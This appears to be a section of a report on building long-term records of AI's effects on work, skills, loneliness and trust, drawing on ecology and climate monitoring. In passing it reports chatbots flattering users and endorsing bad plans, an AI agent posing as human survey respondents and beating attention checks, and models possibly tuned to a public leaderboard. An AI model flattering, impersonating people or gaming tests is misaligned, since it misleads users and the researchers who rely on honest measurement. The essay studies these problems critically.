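METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) reported a pilot in which participants could not choose their tasks. Everyone had eight hours to make the same AI training program run faster. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

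The pilot avoided the refusals because nobody had to work without AI, but its baseline was an older model instead of unaided work. Researchers could link a series of such comparisons, as they link old and new tests, to follow progress from one model to the next. But they couldn't tell how much AI adds in total unless at least one comparison included people working without it.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) makes the same substitution, comparing Anthropic's progress with its own earlier pace rather than with a version of the company that had no AI. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR found models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. Estimates of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending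 on how METR analyzed the benchmarks. Outsiders can't easily check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

### Do people lose the skill?

A developer who refuses to work without AI may still be able to. The best-known evidence that ability itself declines comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology, 2025) studied four Polish centers that introduced AI to highlight possible growths in late 2021. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. Examinations without AI continued after the introduction because the date of each examination determined whether the doctor used it.

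| | Examinations | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before, without AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| After, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

Adenomas are growths that can become cancerous, so a fall of six percentage points matters. The 95% confidence interval was 1.6 to 10.5 points, and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

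Loss of skill is a plausible explanation, but the study is weak evidence for it. It had no comparison centers without AI and only one period before AI was introduced, so it could not test whether detection was already falling. The number of examinations also rose from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may find fewer adenomas. AI usually helps doctors find more adenomas, but the last row of the table shows that the doctors in this study found fewer with AI than they had found unaided a few months earlier. Either these doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, lost a great deal of skill very quickly, or something else also changed, such as the workload or the mix of patients.

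A stronger study would follow the same doctors for longer, include centers that had not yet adopted AI, and test whether detection recovered after some doctors stopped using it. Recovery would be good evidence that AI had caused the fall.

*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) cites a year-long study of cancer specialists who became more productive at first but gradually lost expertise. It also reviews evidence that AI can prevent people from acquiring a skill. In one such experiment, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 mostly junior programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library and gave AI to half of them at random. Those with AI averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others, and did not finish significantly sooner. The random assignment makes this better evidence of cause than the colonoscopy study, though a quiz taken straight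 after one session is a poor measure of skill a year later.

### Following the same people

Loneliness, dependence on chatbots and habits of thought can change slowly, and in opposite directions for different people. According to Denton and colleagues, AI companions can reduce loneliness in people who have a moderate social network, but other users may become dependent or withdraw from human company. If 10% of adults became lonelier and another 10% became less lonely, two surveys of different people would show no change. Surveying the same people repeatedly, in a panel, would reveal both groups.

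Panels are also more precise. If people's answers at two dates have a correlation of 0.7, a panel of 300 measures the average change as accurately as two separate samples of 1,000 each. A panel can still mislead if the people who become most isolated stop replying, so its organizers need to record who left and what they had answered before.

Even a good panel may not show what caused a change. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks, and randomly assigned each person a type of chatbot and conversation. People who used it more each day also reported more loneliness and dependence. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use as well as resulted from it. The study also had no group without a chatbot, and four weeks is a short time for someone's social life to change.

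Denton and colleagues note that such outcomes are hard to trace to a particular model behavior, because people's lives are changing in many other ways. The model may change too, so researchers need to record which version each panel member used and when. Randomly giving some users a less flattering version would give better evidence of cause, but it usually requires the provider's cooperation.

Panels and repeated diaries are also expensive, which makes them hard to run on a large scale. Denton and colleagues add that the findings usually arrive after developers have finished the model and rarely influence how they train the next one. A panel that began before a major release could at least show later whether users' immediate ratings had misled the developers, as they may have with the update that made GPT-4o flatter users.

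### When AI answers the survey

Most large panels now run online, where researchers can't see who is answering. For *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that takes surveys while posing as a person with a given age, education and background. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, which are trick questions meant to catch bots and careless respondents. Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 fake responses, at about five cents each, would have been enough to change the predicted winner in seven national polls before the 2024 US election.

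The experiment shows what is possible but doesn't measure how often it happens. There is better evidence of real people getting help from AI. In *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that about 30% of paid online workers used a language model when asked to summarize a text. Asking workers not to use one and blocking copy and paste cut that share by about half.

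Cheating with AI can hide a loss of skill. For example, people might average 60 points on an online writing test unaided and 85 with a chatbot. If 10% of them cheat in 2026, the overall average is 62.5. If the unaided average falls to 55 by 2030 but 30% cheat, the overall average rises to 64.

Attention checks can no longer be the main defense. Panel companies could verify identities and recruit from lists of home addresses, which would make it harder for one person to run hundreds of fake respondents. Neither step would stop a real member from pasting a question into a chatbot. For tests of skill, the safest remedy is to have people take them in a supervised room. Supervising everyone would be expensive, but researchers could supervise a random part of the sample and test the rest online. They could then compare the two groups' scores to see how far the online scores can be trusted.

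### Does unaided skill still matter?

For many skills, a decline in what people can do without AI matters little if AI is always available, because what counts is how well they work with it. Few people worry that engineers can no longer use a slide rule. Similarly, a programmer who has forgotten syntax she can look up in seconds has lost very little.

One reply is that tools fail, but how much that matters depends on how often they fail and whether the work can wait. Suppose AI raises a hospital's adenoma detection rate from 28% to 32%, while the doctors' unaided rate falls to 22%. If the AI is unavailable for 1% of examinations, then among 10,000 patients the hospital finds adenomas in 396 more people than it did before AI when the tool works, and in 6 fewer when it doesn't. Outages alone would be a poor reason to give up the AI. The calculation would be different for a pilot, who can't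 postpone a landing.

Doctors with AI may find fewer adenomas as their own skill declines, because someone has to notice what the AI misses. The hospital example assumes that their detection rate stays at the higher level. Denton and colleagues argue more generally that people need expertise to supervise AI, and that relying on AI may erode it. This is a stronger reply than the possibility of outages, because it applies whenever the tool is working.

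Checking work and doing it are different skills, so a fall in unaided performance doesn't prove that people have become worse at supervising AI. Researchers could test supervision directly by planting known errors in an AI system's output and counting how many of them people catch. If people who rarely work unaided caught as many as those who often do, there would be much less reason to worry about oversight of that kind of work.

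Unaided skill probably matters most for learners, who have no earlier expertise to fall back on. A student who never struggles through simple proofs may be unable to follow a difficult one, with or without AI. But the harm depends on how the student uses the tool. Denton and colleagues cite evidence that tutoring software from before generative AI improved learning, and early signs that carefully designed AI can support it too. A school that records only how well its pupils work with AI could not tell whether the AI is teaching them or doing their work for them.

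## Choosing what to record and who keeps it

Schools, employers and AI developers could record far more than anyone will pay for, so someone has to choose what to record. Ecologists have long disagreed about how to make this kind of choice. Some want every program to start from a stated question and measure only what helps answer it. Others want to measure many things over a wide area, because the next important change may be one nobody has thought to ask about.

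### The case for starting with a question

Nichols and Williams (2006), in *Monitoring for conservation*, assume that money for monitoring is scarce. They argue that a measurement is most useful when it could change a decision or count against an explanation, and that choosing such measurements requires knowing which decisions and explanations are at stake. A program built around these measurements should therefore yield more knowledge per dollar than "surveillance monitoring", their term for keeping a general watch on nature and gathering data in the hope of finding a use for it.

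Their template is the management of mallard hunting in North America. In 1995, managers adopted four models of the duck population, which differed in how much hunting reduces survival and how much crowding reduces breeding. Each model started with a weight of 25%. Every spring, managers compare a new duck count with each model's prediction, give more weight to the models that predicted well, and use all the models to set the hunting rules.

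Nichols and Williams make four objections to programs that watch for a decline and then react:

- A significance test is a poor trigger for action, because it assumes no change until the evidence is strong and doesn't show what to do.
- Reaching significance can take years, while a species gets closer to extinction.
- Finding a decline and then studying it can cost more than one well-designed program.
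- The follow-up study usually looks for the cause, but managers need a remedy, which may not depend on the cause.

Lindenmayer and Likens made a similar case in 2009, criticizing broad programs in Alberta and Brazil for collecting data before deciding what questions to answer. Haughland, Hero and colleagues (2010), in *Planning forwards*, replied that these programs do have a question, how wildlife responds to many human pressures at once, and that separate small studies can't answer it. Lindenmayer and Likens answered that without planned interventions to compare, such programs may show that conditions are getting worse but rarely why. A yearly survey of AI's effects without a comparison group would have the same weakness.

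### The case for looking widely

The argument for broad monitoring also assumes that some important changes will be unforeseen and that nobody can go back to measure what came before them. It further assumes that a broad record is more likely than a narrow one to reveal or confirm such changes, and that missing them would be worse than wasting some of a broad program's resources.

Nichols and Williams dispute the claim that broad records are better for detecting surprises, because focused programs also lead to chance discoveries. For example, the survey used to set the mallard rules also revealed an unexpected decline in pintail ducks.

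*Allocating monitoring effort in the face of unknown unknowns* (Wintle, Runge and Bekessy, 2010) gives examples in favor of broad monitoring. Staff in Tasmania had counted mammals along roads by spotlight since 1975. When a facial tumor disease spread among Tasmanian devils, researchers used those counts to link it to a fall in the population, without waiting for a new study. In the eastern United States, property owners were the first to notice a disease that was killing bats, and routine bat counts then showed how fast it was spreading. In both cases, the broad record confirmed a suspicion that arose outside the monitoring program. A similar record could confirm a teacher's or nurse's suspicion that AI has changed something.

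Wintle and colleagues also worked out when a broad program deserves the whole budget. Call the question-led program 1 and the broad program 2. Then:

- *q*₁ and *q*₂ are the chances that each program delivers a planned benefit worth *R*;
- *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the chances that each catches an unforeseen harm in time;
- *f* is the chance that such a harm occurs, and *C* is what it would cost.

The broad program is the better choice if:

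*p*₂ − *p*₁ > (*R* / (*f* × *C*)) × (*q*₁ − *q*₂)

In their example, managers of a rare insect hope to add 10 colonies and face a 1% chance of an unforeseen loss of 100. The question-led program has an 80% chance of delivering the benefit and the broad one 30%, so the question-led program adds 5 more colonies on average. The unforeseen loss averages only 1 colony, so the question-led program is better even if the broad one would always prevent that loss and the question-led one never would.

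The best plan was still a mixture, with 57% of a $100,000 budget going to the question-led program. Below about $70,000, that program should get the whole budget. But this result only weakly supports broad monitoring as a defense against surprises. The broad program had at most a 5% chance of catching the unforeseen loss, and that chance was worth only 0.05 colonies. Nearly all the gain from mixing came from having a second chance at the planned benefit.

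The numbers for AI could be very different. Suppose the planned benefit is $10 million and there is a 10% chance of an unforeseen harm costing $1 billion. With the same gap between *q*₁ and *q*₂, the broad program would need to be only five percentage points more likely to catch the harm. Nobody knows the real values, but people have been poor at predicting AI. Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, reports an expert panel's conclusion that few people foresaw, even five years ago, where AI would be today. Failing to predict what AI can do makes unforeseen harms more likely, though it isn't the same as failing to predict the harms themselves.

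A reasonable compromise is to repeat a small, fixed set of measurements chosen to answer stated questions, while leaving some room for new questions and open-ended observation. A survey with space for 40 questions might repeat 25 every time, change 10 as new concerns arise, and let people answer the last 5 in their own words. Wintle and colleagues also suggest publishing the data for other people to search, as a cheaper way to find surprises.

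### Picking the core

Climate scientists have already had to agree on a core set of variables to record. The Global Climate Observing System (GCOS) lists 55 "essential climate variables". Each must be critical for describing the climate and its changes, measurable worldwide with proven methods, and affordable to record and store.

Here is how four possible AI indicators compare on the same criteria:

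| Indicator | Relevance | Feasibility | Cost | In the core? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed jobs | High, since early jobs lead to later ones | Good, from payroll records | Low | Yes |
| How often popular chatbots endorse users' bad plans | High, since many people ask them for advice | Good, with fixed prompts and repeated answers | Low | Yes |
| Unaided writing of sixteen-year-olds | High, and impossible to measure later | Good, in supervised exams | High, but a sample of schools is enough | Yes, every few years |
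| Number of reported AI incidents | Doubtful, since the count also depends on publicity | Poor, since nobody knows how many go unreported | Low | No |

The last indicator fails, although it is easy to collect and popular. According to *AI Index Report 2026*, a summary of Stanford University's yearly collection of AI data, documented incidents rose from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025. But 1,000 actual incidents in each year would produce nearly the same counts if the share documented rose from 23% to 36%. Individual reports are still worth keeping, because they may suggest new questions for the core.

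The criteria are harder to apply to a society than to the climate. Physicists largely agree on what drives the climate, but whether children's handwriting or workers' autonomy is "critical" depends partly on what people value. Nichols and Williams think everyone with a stake should help set a program's objectives, while specialists handle the models and measurements. The same division would suit a baseline program for AI, as long as the organizers settle the core before the results come in.

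### Three standing records

The Global Pulse is the closest of the existing AI records to a fixed core with added questions. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a nonprofit organization, runs it as part of a series of surveys held every two months. CIP's *Global Dialogues* explains that each round combines repeated questions with new scenarios and questions from partners. The repeated questions cover three subjects, as Jackson describes:

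- **Use.** Do employers expect people to use AI? Do people turn to it for personal advice? Do AI agents act without human oversight?
- **Trust.** How much do people trust chatbots to act in their interest, compared with doctors, faith leaders and elected representatives?
- **Impact.** Do people expect AI to improve or worsen such things as the cost of living and their free time over the next decade?

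CIP's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* reports on seven rounds with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. The series is only about two years old. The index found that 58% of people trusted chatbots more than their elected representatives.

Even repeated questions may not give comparable results. Jackson reported that chatbots ranked second for trust, behind family doctors, but in the 2025 index they ranked below both doctors and public research institutions. The rankings alone don't show whether people's trust or the list of institutions changed.

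The mix of countries in the sample may also vary between rounds. Prolific's *Case Studies* explains that in regions where participants are hard to reach, people from any country can join on a first-come, first-served basis. Suppose 60% of people in one country trust chatbots and 40% of people in its neighbor do. If the first country supplies 70% of the region's participants in one round and 30% in the next, measured trust falls from 54% to 46% even though nobody has changed their mind. If CIP had enough participants from each country, it could correct for this by publishing results by country or weighting each country equally in every round.

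Stanford's AI Index covers much more. "Longitudinal tracking remains at the heart of our mission," according to the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). But the index mostly collects other people's measurements, so it can stay constant only where they do. Scores on one programming test rose from 60% to nearly 100% in a year, according to the summary *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), so that test can show little further progress. The opinion data are steadier. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026) charts answers to the same Ipsos polling questions for 2022 to 2025. The index is a good guide to each year's evidence, but anyone using it as a baseline should go back to the original series.

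The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, or AI100, is designed to last the longest. The computer scientist Eric Horvitz proposed it, and Stanford accepted it in 2014. Every five years, a standing committee recruits a new panel of experts to answer what AI100 calls "the same standing questions". In the third report, published in 2026, the panel compared its answers to 12 questions with those of the 2021 panel.

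The questions stay constant, but the answers are expert judgments. Like the OECD's ratings of AI, they could change just because a new panel has different standards. Campus Technology's *New Stanford AI Study To Last 100 Years* (2015) reports that Horvitz also expected people to reinvent the work every several years.

### Who should keep the record

Continuity is only one of the things a keeper needs, but AI100's founders paid more attention to it than most. Horvitz and his wife Mary agreed to fund the study, and Stanford houses it because, as one of the study's organizers told Campus Technology, "it's a pretty good bet that Stanford will be around".

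| Keeper | Data access | Independence | Continuity | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical agency | Very good for jobs and pay, poor for AI use | Good if the law protects it from politicians | Long, but budget cuts and shutdowns cause gaps | Strong legal duties |
| University | Depends on agreements with data holders | Good unless it relies on AI companies' money | The university lasts, but projects may end with a grant | Good if ethics reviews and security are strict |
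| Endowed body | Depends on agreements | Good, though donors may influence its aims | Very good if the endowment is large enough | Depends on its own rules |
| International panel | Mostly published research | No single government controls it | Depends on continued support from members | Low risk, since it handles little personal data |
| AI company | Best for AI use | Poor, since it judges its own products | Can end whenever priorities change | No need to share logs, but outsiders can't check how it uses them |

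No keeper does well on everything, so the records should be divided among several. Statistical agencies are the best choice for employment records. Universities or endowed bodies are better than companies for records of model behavior, since a company could benefit from a flattering result. International panels are more useful for weighing evidence than for producing it. The International Panel on the Information Environment, for example, published the results of an expert survey in September 2026, according to MediaWell's *News Items*.

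In *America's Workforce Desperately Needs a Data Overhaul*, the economist Julia Lane proposes a new National Center for Data and Evidence, outside the federal government, to keep the data. She argues that agencies are too slow at hiring, buying computers and getting approvals. As an example of the result, she cites a 52-page Census Bureau survey that asks one administrator whether AI has increased or decreased the skills of a firm's workers, something an administrator in a firm of a thousand people may know little about.

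Lane's center would start with job postings and résumés. A group of data holders and users would agree on common formats, legal terms and privacy rules. She points to the Urban Institute and the research organization MDRC, which began with government and foundation money. Agencies could later adopt the methods that worked.

The proposal would probably produce faster data, but it has two weaknesses as a plan for baselines. Lane wants the center to be "demand-driven", and demand tends to favor new questions over repeating old ones. A fixed core of questions with its own budget would reduce that risk. The center would also have no legal power to require companies to share data, and the most valuable records of how people use AI are the conversation logs inside AI companies.

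Outsiders could learn from those logs without taking copies. A statistical agency could send every company the same query each month, such as the share of conversations in which users asked for medical advice. The companies would run it on their own systems and return only totals. Auditors could check the answers by adding a known number of artificial conversations to the logs, much as the staff at Mauna Loa check their analyzer with a gas of known content. Few companies are likely to accept this without a law that also binds their competitors.

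### Objections to large-scale monitoring

Privacy is the most serious concern. CIP found that 67% of people use AI for emotional support at least monthly, so conversation logs may contain things that users have told nobody else. An archive that helps researchers could also help the police, an employer or a future government, and today's promises may not bind whoever controls it later. Researchers can record most of the core without logs, by using payroll totals, tests of models and volunteers who give consent. Allowing only queries that return totals reduces the risk further. But nobody has fully resolved the conflict between keeping the raw data, as NOAA did with its voltages, which makes a baseline most useful, and deleting it, which best protects privacy.

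Critics can also argue, as Nichols and Williams do about conservation, that governments would do more good by spending the money on problems they already know about. A short core that mostly reuses existing records largely answers this objection. The objection remains strong against large panels and supervised tests, and their organizers should have to name the decision that each would inform.

A third objection is that companies will try to improve their models' scores rather than their behavior. The *AI Index Report 2026* summary cites research suggesting that models' positions on the Arena leaderboard may partly reflect adaptation to that site. Testers can guard against this by keeping half of their questions secret. If a model endorses 2% of bad plans in the public half and 9% in the secret half, its developer has probably trained it on questions like the public ones. This works only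 as long as the secret questions don't leak, and outsiders have to trust the people who keep them.

Finally, monitoring can become an excuse for doing nothing. Nichols and Williams warn that calls for "more study" are sometimes stalling tactics, and that even honest officials find it easier to collect data than to make a hard decision.

The mallard managers show that monitoring doesn't require delay. They set hunting rules every year using their best estimates, and improve the estimates as they go. Duchan Solis and Mishkin (2024), in *Surveying Surveys*, suggest using continuous surveys of workers in exposed jobs to trigger responses such as retraining and financial support. A government could publish in advance what it would do at different readings and set a date for deciding, whether or not the trend is statistically significant by then. It could still fail to follow its plan, which no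 monitoring program can prevent. But without a record, anyone who wanted to delay could still justify it by saying that nobody knows what was normal before.
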